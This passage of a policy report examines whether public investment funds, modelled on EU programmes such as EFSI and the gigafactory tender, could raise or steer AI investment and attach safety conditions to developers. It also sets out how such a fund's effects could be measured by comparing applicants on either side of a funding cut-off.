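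The gigafactories would help smaller developers mainly by providing computing time that they would otherwise have to raise money for. In return for their payments, the EU and the supporting states receive a share of capacity that they can give to public projects, research centres and AI labs of their choice. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, called governments' country-by-country planning of the programme "completely stupid" and argued that a successful project would have to be Europe-wide and much larger. Spreading sites across at least seven countries makes it less likely that any one developer can use them for a very large training run, although owners have promised to try to make room for exceptionally large workloads when public buyers ask.

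EuroHPC JU expects to choose the winners in early 2027, and the sites have up to 18 months to open. By then, a start-up that needs computing power in 2026 will have found it elsewhere, moved to a larger partner or closed.

### Firms that test, audit and secure AI

Organisations that check AI systems raise far less money than those that build them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, announced about $17 million from the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme, in October 2024. Irregular, a company that tests how AI systems withstand attack, announced $80 million in September 2025 from investors led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Goodfire, which builds tools for studying the inner workings of models, raised $50 million in April 2025 from investors including Anthropic. Each figure covers a single funding round, and the organisations may have raised more since.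 Together, the three rounds come to less than 0.4% of the cost of one gigawatt campus.

The British government's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) counted 524 firms in the United Kingdom that sell AI assurance services, such as testing and auditing, and estimated that they add about £1 billion a year to the economy. Only 84 of them specialise in AI assurance. Most of the others probably sell it as a sideline to consulting, accounting or software.

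Evaluators need far fewer chips than developers, so the small sums invested in them do not alone show a funding gap. The better argument for a gap is that the public gains most when an evaluator finds a dangerous flaw, but does not pay for the work. The natural customers are a handful of developers, and an evaluator that depends on their fees has a reason not to upset them. Private investors will see a small market whose best customers may not want the product.

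The funding gap probably varies across this field. Security companies can sell to banks, hospitals and governments as well as to AI developers, and Irregular's investors include some of the best-known US venture firms. A public fund that bought into its next round could easily replace private money. Goodfire's tools also have commercial uses. Public money is much more likely to add to total funding for independent evaluators of frontier models, which have few customers and depend heavily on donors.

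Besides money, these evaluators need access to models, which developers may refuse to give, and they compete with those developers for the same few specialists. If a law made audits compulsory, evaluators would have paying customers, and private investors might then supply the capital. Until then, 1% of the gigafactories' €10 billion could help fund them. That would be €100 million, more than six times METR's 2024 grant.

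A leveraged fund is a poor way to deliver that money. A non-profit evaluator has no shares to sell and no profits from which to repay a loan, so it needs a grant or a contract lasting several years. Neither would bring in much private capital, and managers judged on the multiplier would have little reason to offer either.

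## Whether conditions on public money can make AI developers safer or more accountable

Frontier developers can easily raise private money. This affects steering as well as total investment, because a company accepts conditions on public money only if the value of the support outweighs the burden of meeting them.

### When a company accepts

Suppose a public fund offers a developer a ten-year loan of €1 billion at an interest rate one percentage point below what private lenders charge. The developer saves €10 million a year, and at a discount rate of 5% the total saving is worth about €77 million today. The developer will turn the loan down if its obligations would cost more than that. If the developer repaid the principal in ten equal yearly instalments instead of all at the end, the benefit would fall to about €46 million.

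Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day, so the whole benefit of such a loan equals roughly half a day of revenue. Delaying a new model for a few weeks while outsiders tested it could easily cost a company of that size more than that, even if most customers kept paying for the old model.

The same loan is worth more to a developer that private lenders consider risky. If those lenders would charge five percentage points more than the fund does, the saving is worth about €386 million. If they would refuse to lend at all, the loan is worth whatever profit the developer can make with it, and the fund can ask for a lot in return.

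Now suppose the fund offers the €77 million benefit to three developers, in return for obligations that each would find more or less expensive.

| Developer | Extra cost of complying | Response | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already does everything the fund asks | €0 | Accepts | None |
| Does some of it | €50 million | Accepts | Starts to comply fully |
| Does little of it | €300 million | Declines | None |

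The fund gives away €154 million and changes one company's behaviour. It could try to exclude the company that already complies, but that would penalise developers for complying early and encourage others to wait until they were paid to do so.

A developer that declines the public loan can still borrow privately, and may even find this easier. If the loan replaces private money at a developer that accepts the conditions, those investors can put their money elsewhere. Some of the venture capital studies found such displacement, but none tracked where the money went.

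The developer also has to keep to the conditions after it signs. If the fund's only penalty is to withdraw the discount, a developer with two years of the loan left would lose less than €19 million by breaking its promises, while the cost of keeping them might have grown along with its models. The fund would also need the right to recover what the developer saved in earlier years, and the developer would count that risk against signing.

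### What EFSI's targets achieved

EFSI's lawmakers and managers set targets and limits for the whole portfolio, a milder method than imposing conditions. The clearest success was climate action, which they wanted to receive at least 40% of the financing in the infrastructure and innovation window. According to the European Court of Auditors, the share had reached 43%, or €20.8 billion, by the end of 2022.

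EFSI's climate target did not cover the small-firm window, which made up 31% of the portfolio, or the financing for smaller companies inside the infrastructure window. If none of this money went to climate action, climate action received about 24% of everything EFSI signed. Nobody measured the true share, which is probably higher.

Meeting a target also does not prove that the target redirected any money. If an ordinary EIB portfolio would have reached 35%, EFSI could have shifted at most eight points. EU Reporter's *Too soon to call #JunckerPlan a success* reports that, around 2019, the campaign groups Counter Balance and CEE Bankwatch Network found that EFSI supported climate action only moderately more than standard EIB lending did, and had not boosted such investment in central and eastern Europe. They also counted €2.6 billion of guarantees for fossil fuel projects and €5 billion for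 carbon-intensive transport. The groups were campaigning for stricter rules and wrote before the fund had finished investing, but they were right to compare EFSI with ordinary EIB lending.

The limit on geographical concentration worked less well. Spain, France and Italy received €30 billion, or 49% of the infrastructure and innovation window, which exceeded the Steering Board's indicative ceiling of 45% for any three countries. Exceeding it had no consequences. The European Commission attributed the excess to the fund's market-driven design. Across both windows, the three countries received just under 44%. They also have large economies, and the campaign groups noted that Greece, Finland, Bulgaria and Slovakia had done better relative to their size.

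EFSI's law also listed support for less-developed regions as one of its nine objectives, but the EIB Group recorded only €0.5 billion under that heading, or 0.6% of the total. Poorer regions may have received a larger share, because the EIB Group sorted operations by their main purpose, and a power line in a poor region would normally count as energy. Still, hardly any operation had regional development as its main purpose.

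The firm climate target was met and the loose geographical limit was not, which suggests that firmness helps, though other differences may explain more. Europe had plenty of wind farms and building renovations ready for finance, and a banker can find a climate project in most countries more easily than a good project in a particular country. If enough safer AI developers were already looking for money, a target that half of an AI portfolio should go to them would be easy to meet and would change little.

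### What the fund did not know about its recipients

A fund needs to know how much its support is worth before it can ask for something in return. The European Court of Auditors found that neither the EIB Group nor the Commission had collected data on how much cheaper EFSI-supported loans were, or on how banks shared the advantage with their clients.

As a rough guide, the southern European lender mentioned earlier charged 1.35 percentage points less interest on guaranteed loans than on its usual ones, so a client that would otherwise have paid the higher rate saved about €8,500 a year on the average loan. Over five years that is worth about €37,000, which would pay for some extra paperwork but not for a serious outside evaluation of an AI model.

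Enforcement would also have been difficult. The auditors requested 187 types of record about operations and their recipients, and found thousands of missing values, including names, addresses and the amount of support. The European Investment Fund routinely made on-the-spot checks of loan operations in the small-firm window, but it made only two monitoring visits for equity products in the period the auditors examined, both in 2022. These gaps did limited harm because EFSI required little of the companies it financed. A fund that promised safer AI would have to know which developers held its money and inspect them often.

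### Conditions in InvestEU and the US CHIPS Act

InvestEU inherited much of EFSI's approach. The 2021 law that created it set a 30% climate spending target, and large projects go through checks on their climate, environmental and social effects. Counter Balance criticised the lack of policy direction and the EU's failure to require industry to combine lower emissions with more productive investment. The group wanted the EU to settle this before copying the model in the European Competitiveness Fund.

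Counter Balance blames vague definitions, but the need for companies to accept the terms suggests another cause. A company with ample money of its own can reject a demanding offer. Officials who have to reach a large investment total need such companies because they have big projects ready, so the officials have a reason to keep the demands light. Stricter definitions would help only if the officials could also accept a smaller total.

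The US CHIPS Act of 2022, which offered $39 billion in grants and other incentives for chip factories, went much further. The law let the government reclaim grants from companies that significantly expanded chipmaking in China within ten years. In a 2023 funding notice, the Commerce Department also required companies seeking more than $150 million to submit a plan for their workers' childcare and to agree to share part of any cash flow that greatly exceeded their forecasts, up to 75% of the grant.

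Chipmakers accepted the conditions because the grants were large. Intel's award of about $7.9 billion was worth roughly ninety times as much as the cheap loan in the example above, so a childcare plan was a small demand by comparison. A chipmaker could also promise not to build in China more easily than an AI developer could promise that a model is safe, and satellite photographs or company accounts would soon reveal a new factory there.

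In August 2025, nine months after the final award, a new administration rewrote the deal. The government agreed to take 9.9% of Intel for $8.9 billion, most of it grant money that officials had promised but not yet paid. Intel announced that the government would drop its rights to reclaim, or share profits on, the $2.2 billion it had already paid. The government received no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. The public may make a lot of money from the shares, but the government gave up rights over Intel's conduct to get them.

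Intel was struggling at the time, and the government wanted it to survive. A threat to withdraw money is hard to believe when doing so would cause a project the government badly wants to fail, and this weakens conditions on public money generally. A European government that had financed its only frontier developer would face the same problem if the developer stopped admitting evaluators.

### What the gigafactory tender requires

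The EU's gigafactory tender attaches more obligations to public money than EFSI did, and most of them concern who controls the site. EuroHPC JU requires each bidder to appoint a coordinator based in the EU and effectively controlled by Europeans. Its definition of control includes majority ownership, special voting rights, the make-up of the board, and commercial or financial ties. Qualified staff must run the critical systems from inside the EU, and operating data must stay there under European law. By the fourth year after opening, the site should run on European-controlled cloud and AI software.

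The public authorities also keep some control after signing. Substantial changes to a site's ownership, finances or purpose will need approval from a Public Governance Body, which will monitor who uses the machines. The operator must get the body's approval before giving access to foreign customers who might raise concerns about the EU's security or interests.

Some of the requirements concern AI safety. Bidders must comply with the EU's AI Act and with data protection law, and sites used for sensitive work need stronger cybersecurity. The public buyers will take 40% to 50% of their first computing time as ready-made AI services for public administrations and small firms. These services include guardrails (filters that block harmful inputs or outputs) and tools for auditing compliance with the AI Act. The Commission also wants European AI to meet EU standards "on data protection, safety,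 security, and ethics", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*.

A promise to comply with the AI Act adds no obligation for a bidder, since the law already applies to it, so the promise is not a condition in Mazzucato and Rodrik's sense. The rules on control and data do add obligations, but they apply to the company that runs the facility. A developer that rents chips there to train a model is subject to the screening, which is meant to protect European interests, and to whatever the AI Act already requires of it.

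The tender also illustrates the acceptance condition, because the authorities relaxed the rules where they most needed private companies to agree to them. Large cloud companies can rent computing power anywhere, which helps to explain why the tender may exempt their services from the rules on European control. The Council of the EU had strengthened the safeguards on foreign consortium members when it amended the underlying law, according to a Council text. Yet companies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and India can take part, and Economía Digital's *Bruselas abre las gigafactorías de IA a países de fuera* (2026) describes this openness as a way to attract capital.

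The authorities have more freedom with the computing time they buy, because they can give it to whomever they choose. EuroHPC JU and the member states could reserve part of their share for developers that publish safety tests or admit outside evaluators. A university laboratory or young company offered €5 million of free computing would have a strong reason to accept these conditions, because it would gain the full €5 million rather than a small discount. The conditions would reach only developers that need free computing.

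### Obligations that a fund could place on AI developers

Policymakers could ask an AI developer for several kinds of commitment, which differ in cost and in how easily an outsider can check them.

| Obligation | What an outsider can check | Main cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation before release | Whether evaluators had the model, the tools and the time they asked for | Staff time and possible delay |
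| Evaluators' right to publish | The contract between the two parties | Bad publicity, disclosure of technical details |
| Incident reporting | Only incidents that staff, customers or records reveal | Legal risk and embarrassment |
| Security against theft | Results of audits and staged break-ins | Slower research, expensive equipment |
| Limits on use | Customer contracts and samples of usage records | Lost sales |

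An evaluation programme that cost a developer €5 million a year in fees and staff would come to about €39 million over ten years in present value, so the cheap loan could cover it. A promise to withhold any model that failed the evaluation might cost the developer billions. A fund can therefore much more easily afford to pay a frontier developer for information about its models than for a commitment to withhold those that fail.

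An evaluator with the right to publish its findings can warn customers, investors and regulators, who can put pressure on the developer at no cost to the fund. Without that right, an evaluator that finds a dangerous flaw may be able to tell only the developer. Some developers already let outsiders test their models and publish the results, on terms the developers negotiate. For them, a public contract would mainly prevent them from tightening those terms after an unwelcome report.

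Incident reporting is the hardest of these conditions to enforce, because an inspector cannot easily tell what a company left out. If the fund also demanded its money back after every serious incident, developers would have a reason to report fewer of them. The fund would do better to impose heavy penalties for concealing incidents and none for reporting them honestly.

Small developers would accept far more conditions than large ones, since many have no other source of money. But models that have few users and are far from the frontier are usually less dangerous, so the fund has the most influence over developers where its conditions would usually reduce risk least. A fund could get around this by agreeing on lasting obligations while a company is young. For example, it could buy a special share in each of 100 start-ups. These shares would carry no right to profits but would let the fund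 block any weakening of the companies' safety rules. This right would become more important if one of the start-ups grew into a frontier developer.

Founders with other offers would refuse a public veto, and later investors would pay less for shares in a company that had one, or insist that the company buy it back. A fund that invests through venture capital managers, as EFSI mostly did in its small-firm window, would also have to persuade every manager to write the veto into each deal. But the idea has a precedent in EU investment, since the Public Governance Body in the gigafactory tender holds a similar right over changes of ownership.

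### Government shareholdings

In the United States, the debate has moved from conditions toward ownership. Deutscher (2026), in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*, reported that in June President Trump confirmed talks about public stakes in AI developers. Trump described a concept in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies", but the size of the stakes was undecided. A few weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had agreed to give $2 billion in grants to IBM, GlobalFoundries and seven other companies working on quantum computing in exchange for shares.

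In July, OpenAI was in early talks about giving the government 5% of its shares, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Sam Altman wanted other leading AI companies to do the same. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). Neither OpenAI nor the government appears to have announced an agreement since.

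This plan reverses the bargain behind a leveraged fund, because the company would give something to the government. It would presumably hope for political goodwill or for less pressure to accept larger public stakes, such as the 50% that Bernie Sanders proposed. The government would put in no money, so it would have none to withdraw if the company behaved badly.

A 5% stake would not let the government outvote other shareholders, and it might make the government more reluctant to regulate. If a developer were worth $1 trillion, the public's stake would be worth $50 billion, and a safety rule that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the public $5 billion on paper. Citizens would notice that loss if they received a yearly dividend from the shares. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) also raised the question of regulatory conflicts. The conflict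 is not entirely new, because the government already taxes AI companies' profits. But tax revenue comes from the whole economy, while a shareholding would tie the public's gain to a few companies that the government's own agencies must supervise.

A small government stake could still improve safety if it came with a board seat, which would let the government learn about incidents early, or with a veto over certain releases. The Intel deal, the largest recent precedent, included neither.

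### Buying from developers and regulating them

Procurement also gives a government little influence over the largest companies. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would earn $68 billion a year, and a $500 million public contract would be less than 1% of that. Many ministries buying together could have more influence, especially if banks and hospitals copied their terms. But a government may be less cautious than the developer. A defence ministry, for example, could use a contract to press a developer to loosen its limits on use.

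Laws apply to developers whether or not they accept public money, and three American states now have them for frontier developers. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) compares them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers and incident reports within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), calls it the first state law to require such audits.

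These laws already cover much of what a fund might ask for. Once Illinois requires audits, a fund that paid a large developer to undergo one would be paying it to obey the law. The fund would have to ask for more, such as a right for the auditors to publish everything they find, or stronger security than any law requires.

New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, about as much revenue as Anthropic made every eight minutes in the third quarter. Losing the cheap loan would cost a developer far more. A large company probably has stronger reasons to comply than the fine, since an open breach would alarm customers and invite a tougher law. The EU can impose much larger fines. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide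 turnover, which is about $2 billion for a company with revenue of $68 billion.

Congress could override the state laws, and New York's $500 million revenue threshold leaves out a young company that has trained a powerful model but sold little. Conditions on public support could reach some of these companies, and would have the most effect on them because they are likely to need the money.

### Whether others would copy the conditions

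Supporters of conditions make a good argument that a fund may not need to reach every developer if its terms become the standard that private investors and other companies adopt. Leverage helps because a public lender that supplies €50 million of a €500 million financing can insist on obligations that cover the whole company. Its co-investors then have a stake in a company that meets those obligations. If they find that the obligations do little harm or reduce unpleasant surprises, they may ask for the same terms in their next deal.

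In development finance, the International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies, had environmental and social rules for the projects it financed. In 2003 ten private banks adopted the Equator Principles, which applied rules based on these to their own lending for large projects. More than a hundred financial institutions later signed up. Banks often lend to the same dam or pipeline together, so they had a practical reason to use one set of rules, and the public lender had already written one.

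The case also shows how such a norm can weaken. The principles are voluntary, the banks judge their own compliance, and campaigners have long complained that signatories still finance harmful projects. In 2024 four of the largest American banks left, including Citigroup, which had helped found the scheme. The number of signatories is also poor evidence that lending changed, because the first banks to sign may have been those with the fewest harmful projects.

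Safety norms have also spread among AI developers with no public fund involved. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published its own framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such frameworks. California then made the frameworks compulsory for large frontier developers, and New York and Illinois followed within a year. Companies were probably copying rivals, responding to governments and trying to influence future laws.

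A published framework was easy to copy, which may be why it spread so fast. More demanding commitments, such as a promise to stop training at a certain point, have spread much less. EFSI offers no example of either, since it asked companies for little that others could have copied. A fund would be most likely to start a norm by requiring something that is easy to do, easy to check and not yet common, such as a standard contract that lets evaluators publish. A philanthropic foundation or an industry body could also write that contract, without making a €1 billion loan.

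## How a fund's effect on AI investment could be tested

The managers of an AI fund could test whether their money and conditions changed anything, but they would have to plan the test before the first investment, which nobody did for EFSI.

### Why EFSI's effect is still in dispute

To measure EFSI's effect, evaluators needed a group of similar projects that had applied but not received support. The fund's procedures did not produce one, because applicants did not compete for a fixed number of places and the Investment Committee kept its refusals confidential.

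Evaluators also had poor records of the firms that received money. When the European Court of Auditors asked the EIB for a document explaining its EFSI data fields, the bank replied that none existed. The missing names and addresses are a particular obstacle because researchers must identify a firm before they can look up its accounts.

The Commission said the data would come too late. That is a good reason to do the study later, but it does not explain why nobody arranged in 2015 to collect the data. Frayman's study of EIB borrowers shows that outsiders could do part of the work even without such preparation.

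In March 2025 the European Court of Auditors recommended that the Commission develop a method for assessing afterwards how much of the investment under future guarantee programmes would not have happened without them. The recommendation does not cover InvestEU, and its deadline is "once a programme has been set up" rather than a calendar date. The first programme assessed this way would most likely be the proposed European Competitiveness Fund, which would merge 14 existing programmes. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment of the European Competitiveness Fund* describes the fund as a "leverage tool".

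According to the Council of the European Union, the Commission was willing to consider the recommendation through targeted surveys or structured interviews. The Council accepted that estimating causal effects is expensive and imprecise, but wanted more effort. Another survey would still rely on companies' own accounts.

### Comparing applicants on either side of a cut-off

When a fund receives more good applications than it can finance, the firms it turns down can serve as a comparison group. Independent assessors score every applicant, and the fund supports the highest scorers until its money runs out. Researchers compare the firms just above the cut-off with those just below it, a method called regression discontinuity. A firm that won with 81 points probably differs little from one that lost with 79, so a large gap between them afterwards is likely to come from the support.

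Comparing successful and unsuccessful applicants from the same round reduces the timing problem that weakens studies of large loans, because the unsuccessful firms had expansion plans too.

Firms with higher scores might still do slightly better without any help, and researchers allow for this with an equation such as:

*private money raised = a + b × (score − cut-off) + effect × funded*

Here "funded" is 1 for winners and 0 for losers, and b is the extra money associated with each additional point. Suppose winners average two points above the cut-off and raise €10 million each, while losers average two points below it and raise €7 million. If each point is associated with an extra €0.25 million, the four-point difference in scores accounts for €1 million of the €3 million gap, and the estimated effect of the support is the remaining €2 million.

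The method fails if assessors can push a favoured applicant above the funding cutoff, so they should not know in advance where the cutoff will be. Researchers can also check whether applicants on either side of it were similar before the award.

### Two grant programmes that worked this way

The US Department of Energy's Small Business Innovation Research programme gives small firms grants to test new technology. Officials ranked about ten applicants in each competition, and a separate office decided how many would win, usually one or two. *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014) used these rankings to study first-stage grants of up to $150,000. Winning raised a firm's chance of later receiving venture capital from 10% to 19%. The gain was about 17 percentage points for firms less than three years old and 9 for older ones.

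*The Causal Effects of R&D Grants* (Santoleri, Mina and colleagues, 2022) studies the EU's SME Instrument, which gave small firms up to €2.5 million for research and development. Four experts scored each proposal without seeing one another's marks. The study covers 14,904 applications and 719 grants across 176 competitions. The table also includes results for the American programme from Howell's *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (2019).

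| | US energy grants | EU SME Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1995–2013 | 2014–2017 |
| Typical grant | $150,000 | €1.6 million |
| Chance of later private investment | From 10% to 19% | Up 7 to 12 points, against an average of 4% |
| Employees | +19% | +24% to 33% |
| Revenue | +15% | +28% to 48% |

The European revenue estimates are the least precise. The percentages can also be misleading, because most of these firms raise little or no private equity. Santoleri and colleagues found that a grant increased the amount raised by 46% to 97%, but by their rough calculation this was only about €124,000 per firm. That is 8 cents per euro of grant, although they could follow the last winners for less than two years.

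EFSI's method would have produced a very different estimate. The grants usually covered 70% of a project's cost, so a €1.6 million grant would have counted as about €2.3 million of investment mobilised. The other €0.7 million would have counted as private finance if it came from private sources.

The SME Instrument also provides a test of whether public approval alone attracts investors, as EFSI's supporters believe. Firms that scored at least 12 out of 15 but went unfunded because the budget had run out received a certificate called the Seal of Excellence. On almost every measure, they did no better than firms that scored too low to receive it. An EIB loan may be a stronger signal, because the bank risks money on it and because the seal went to about a third of applicants. Still, an AI fund should not assume that a safety certificate without money would help a developer raise capital.

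Both programmes gave grants to small firms, and the typical SME Instrument applicant had eight employees. The size of their effects is therefore weak evidence about guarantees or large AI developers, but the method could work for any fund that ranks its applicants.

### What an AI fund would need to measure

Researchers would first need to know how much private money each applicant raised, including loans and long-term computing contracts as well as share sales. Commercial databases record many share sales but few of the other deals. The fund should therefore require every applicant to agree, before learning whether it was selected, to report its finances for several years. Rejected firms would otherwise have little reason to do so.

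To measure steering, researchers would also need to track where private investors put their money. They could start by asking each applicant which investors had offered it money. Suppose a venture capital firm offers €10 million to a developer, but the developer takes public money with safety obligations instead. If the firm then invests its €10 million in a rival with no such obligations, the fund has indirectly helped that rival grow.

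The fund's managers should also track the market as a whole. For example, developers that meet the fund's obligations might raise €2 billion in the year before it opens and €3 billion three years later, while funding for all other developers rises from €8 billion to €17 billion. Compliant developers would be raising 50% more, but their share of the total would have fallen from 20% to 15%. The fund may not have caused either change, so researchers would need to compare these trends with those in countries or parts of the industry that it does not serve.

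Outside evaluators would have to judge safety conduct, using the same checklist for winning and losing applicants, when they apply and every year afterwards. They should test what a developer does, for instance by staging a break-in or checking whether it followed its own safety framework before a release, rather than rely on published documents. Ideally the evaluators would not know which firms had won, and the fund would pay the losing firms for their time.

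Comparing applicants on either side of a single cut-off cannot separate the effect of the money from the effect of the conditions, because winners receive both. The fund could randomly assign stricter conditions to some winners with similar scores. If both groups behaved alike a few years later, the stricter conditions would have achieved little.

### One fund, scored two ways

Suppose a fund gives €5 million to each of the 200 highest-scoring AI companies that apply, at a cost of €1 billion. These companies also raise an average of €30 million each from private investors for their projects. All the figures in this example are invented.

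Project costs add up to €7 billion, including €6 billion of private finance, so the fund reports a multiplier of 7. Researchers then compare companies near the cut-off after three years, adjusting for differences in their scores.

| Average per company | Just above | Just below | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public money | €5 million | €0 | €5 million |
| Private money | €30 million | €26 million | €4 million |
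| Total | €35 million | €26 million | €9 million |
| Safety obligations met at application, out of 10 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Safety obligations met three years later, out of 10 | 7 | 4 | 3 |

If all 200 winners gained as much as those near the cut-off, the fund added €1.8 billion of investment, or €1.80 for each public euro, of which €0.80 was extra private money. This may be an overestimate, since companies at the top of the ranking might have found it easiest to raise money anyway.

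Now suppose the investor records show that, for each winner, private investors moved €2 million from a losing company to the winner. Without the fund, both would have raised €28 million. Total private investment has not changed, so the fund has added only its own €1 billion. But it has moved €400 million of private money toward companies that now meet more of the obligations. This result might satisfy a government that wanted to steer AI investment, but would disappoint one that wanted more of it.

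The safety results also depend on comparing winners with losers. Winners went from three obligations to seven, but losers went from three to four without any support, perhaps because of a new law. The fund can therefore be credited with three of the winners' four additional obligations.

### Too few firms, and the wrong ones

A researcher would need about 240 firms on each side of the cut-off to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as Howell's, a rise from 10% to 19%, at the usual significance level. That is true even if the fund chose the winners by lot. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and the EU's gigafactory tender will choose at most seven sites.

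Small samples have also limited earlier studies. The Department of Energy's second-stage grants attracted so few applicants per competition that Howell used a simpler comparison of winners and losers, which would overstate the benefit if the losers were weaker firms. Bondonio, Biagi and Stancik, in *Counterfactual Impact Evaluation of Public Funding of Innovation, Investment and R&D*, found no additional effect of EU funding on jobs or sales, and thought the most likely reason was that too few firms in their data had received it.

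AI funding is also very uneven, so one large round can distort a group's average. If one of 30 firms raised €1.7 billion, as Mistral did in September 2025, the average would rise by about €57 million. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing how many firms raised money or by using percentage changes.

The test also does not cover developers that do not apply. Among winners of the Department of Energy's first-stage grants, 37% did not apply for a second-stage grant of up to $1 million. Howell found that 19% of these firms had received venture capital within two years of their first grant, compared with 8% or 9% of those that applied. In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a summary of her research, she attributes the decision not to apply partly to eligibility rules, which barred firms that had changed their business strategy or were more than half owned by investors.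 Frontier developers with plenty of private money would probably not apply to an AI fund for similar reasons.

If a frontier developer accepts support, the fund could record the developer's budget, safety plans and other offers of finance before signing, then ask outsiders to compare these with what happened. This would provide much weaker evidence than a cut-off would, because plans change for many reasons.

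### A changing market and effects on rivals

More than two-thirds of the effect Howell found on venture capital appeared within two years, so a test of an AI fund could give useful results fairly soon. But the market might be different by then. The American grants helped less when venture capital was plentiful, so a test during a boom could underestimate what the same fund would achieve in a slump. If the fund ran several rounds a year, as the SME Instrument did, researchers could see how the effect changed.

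A fund can also affect the losers, in which case they no longer show what would have happened without it. Howell looked for signs that winners had taken venture capital from losers. Investors tend to back nearby companies, so any such effect should be stronger where the competing firms came from the same city. It was slightly larger there, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. She could not test whether money had moved from firms that never applied. Santoleri and colleagues found no sign of displacement in a similar test. AI developers compete for the same chips and specialists wherever they are, so comparing firms by location would be a less useful test for an AI fund.

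Effects on other firms can also be positive. The EU grants led to more new firms in the same region and sector, and Cohen et al. (2026) report that the American energy awards can stimulate complementary innovation elsewhere. If losing applicants benefited this way, the comparison would underestimate the programme's effect.

Safety practices could also spread from winners to losers. If a winner published a good contract for outside evaluation and the losers copied it, the gap between the two groups at the cut-off would shrink even though the fund had improved the conduct of both. Evaluators of the fund would also need to follow some developers that never applied, preferably in countries where the fund does not operate.
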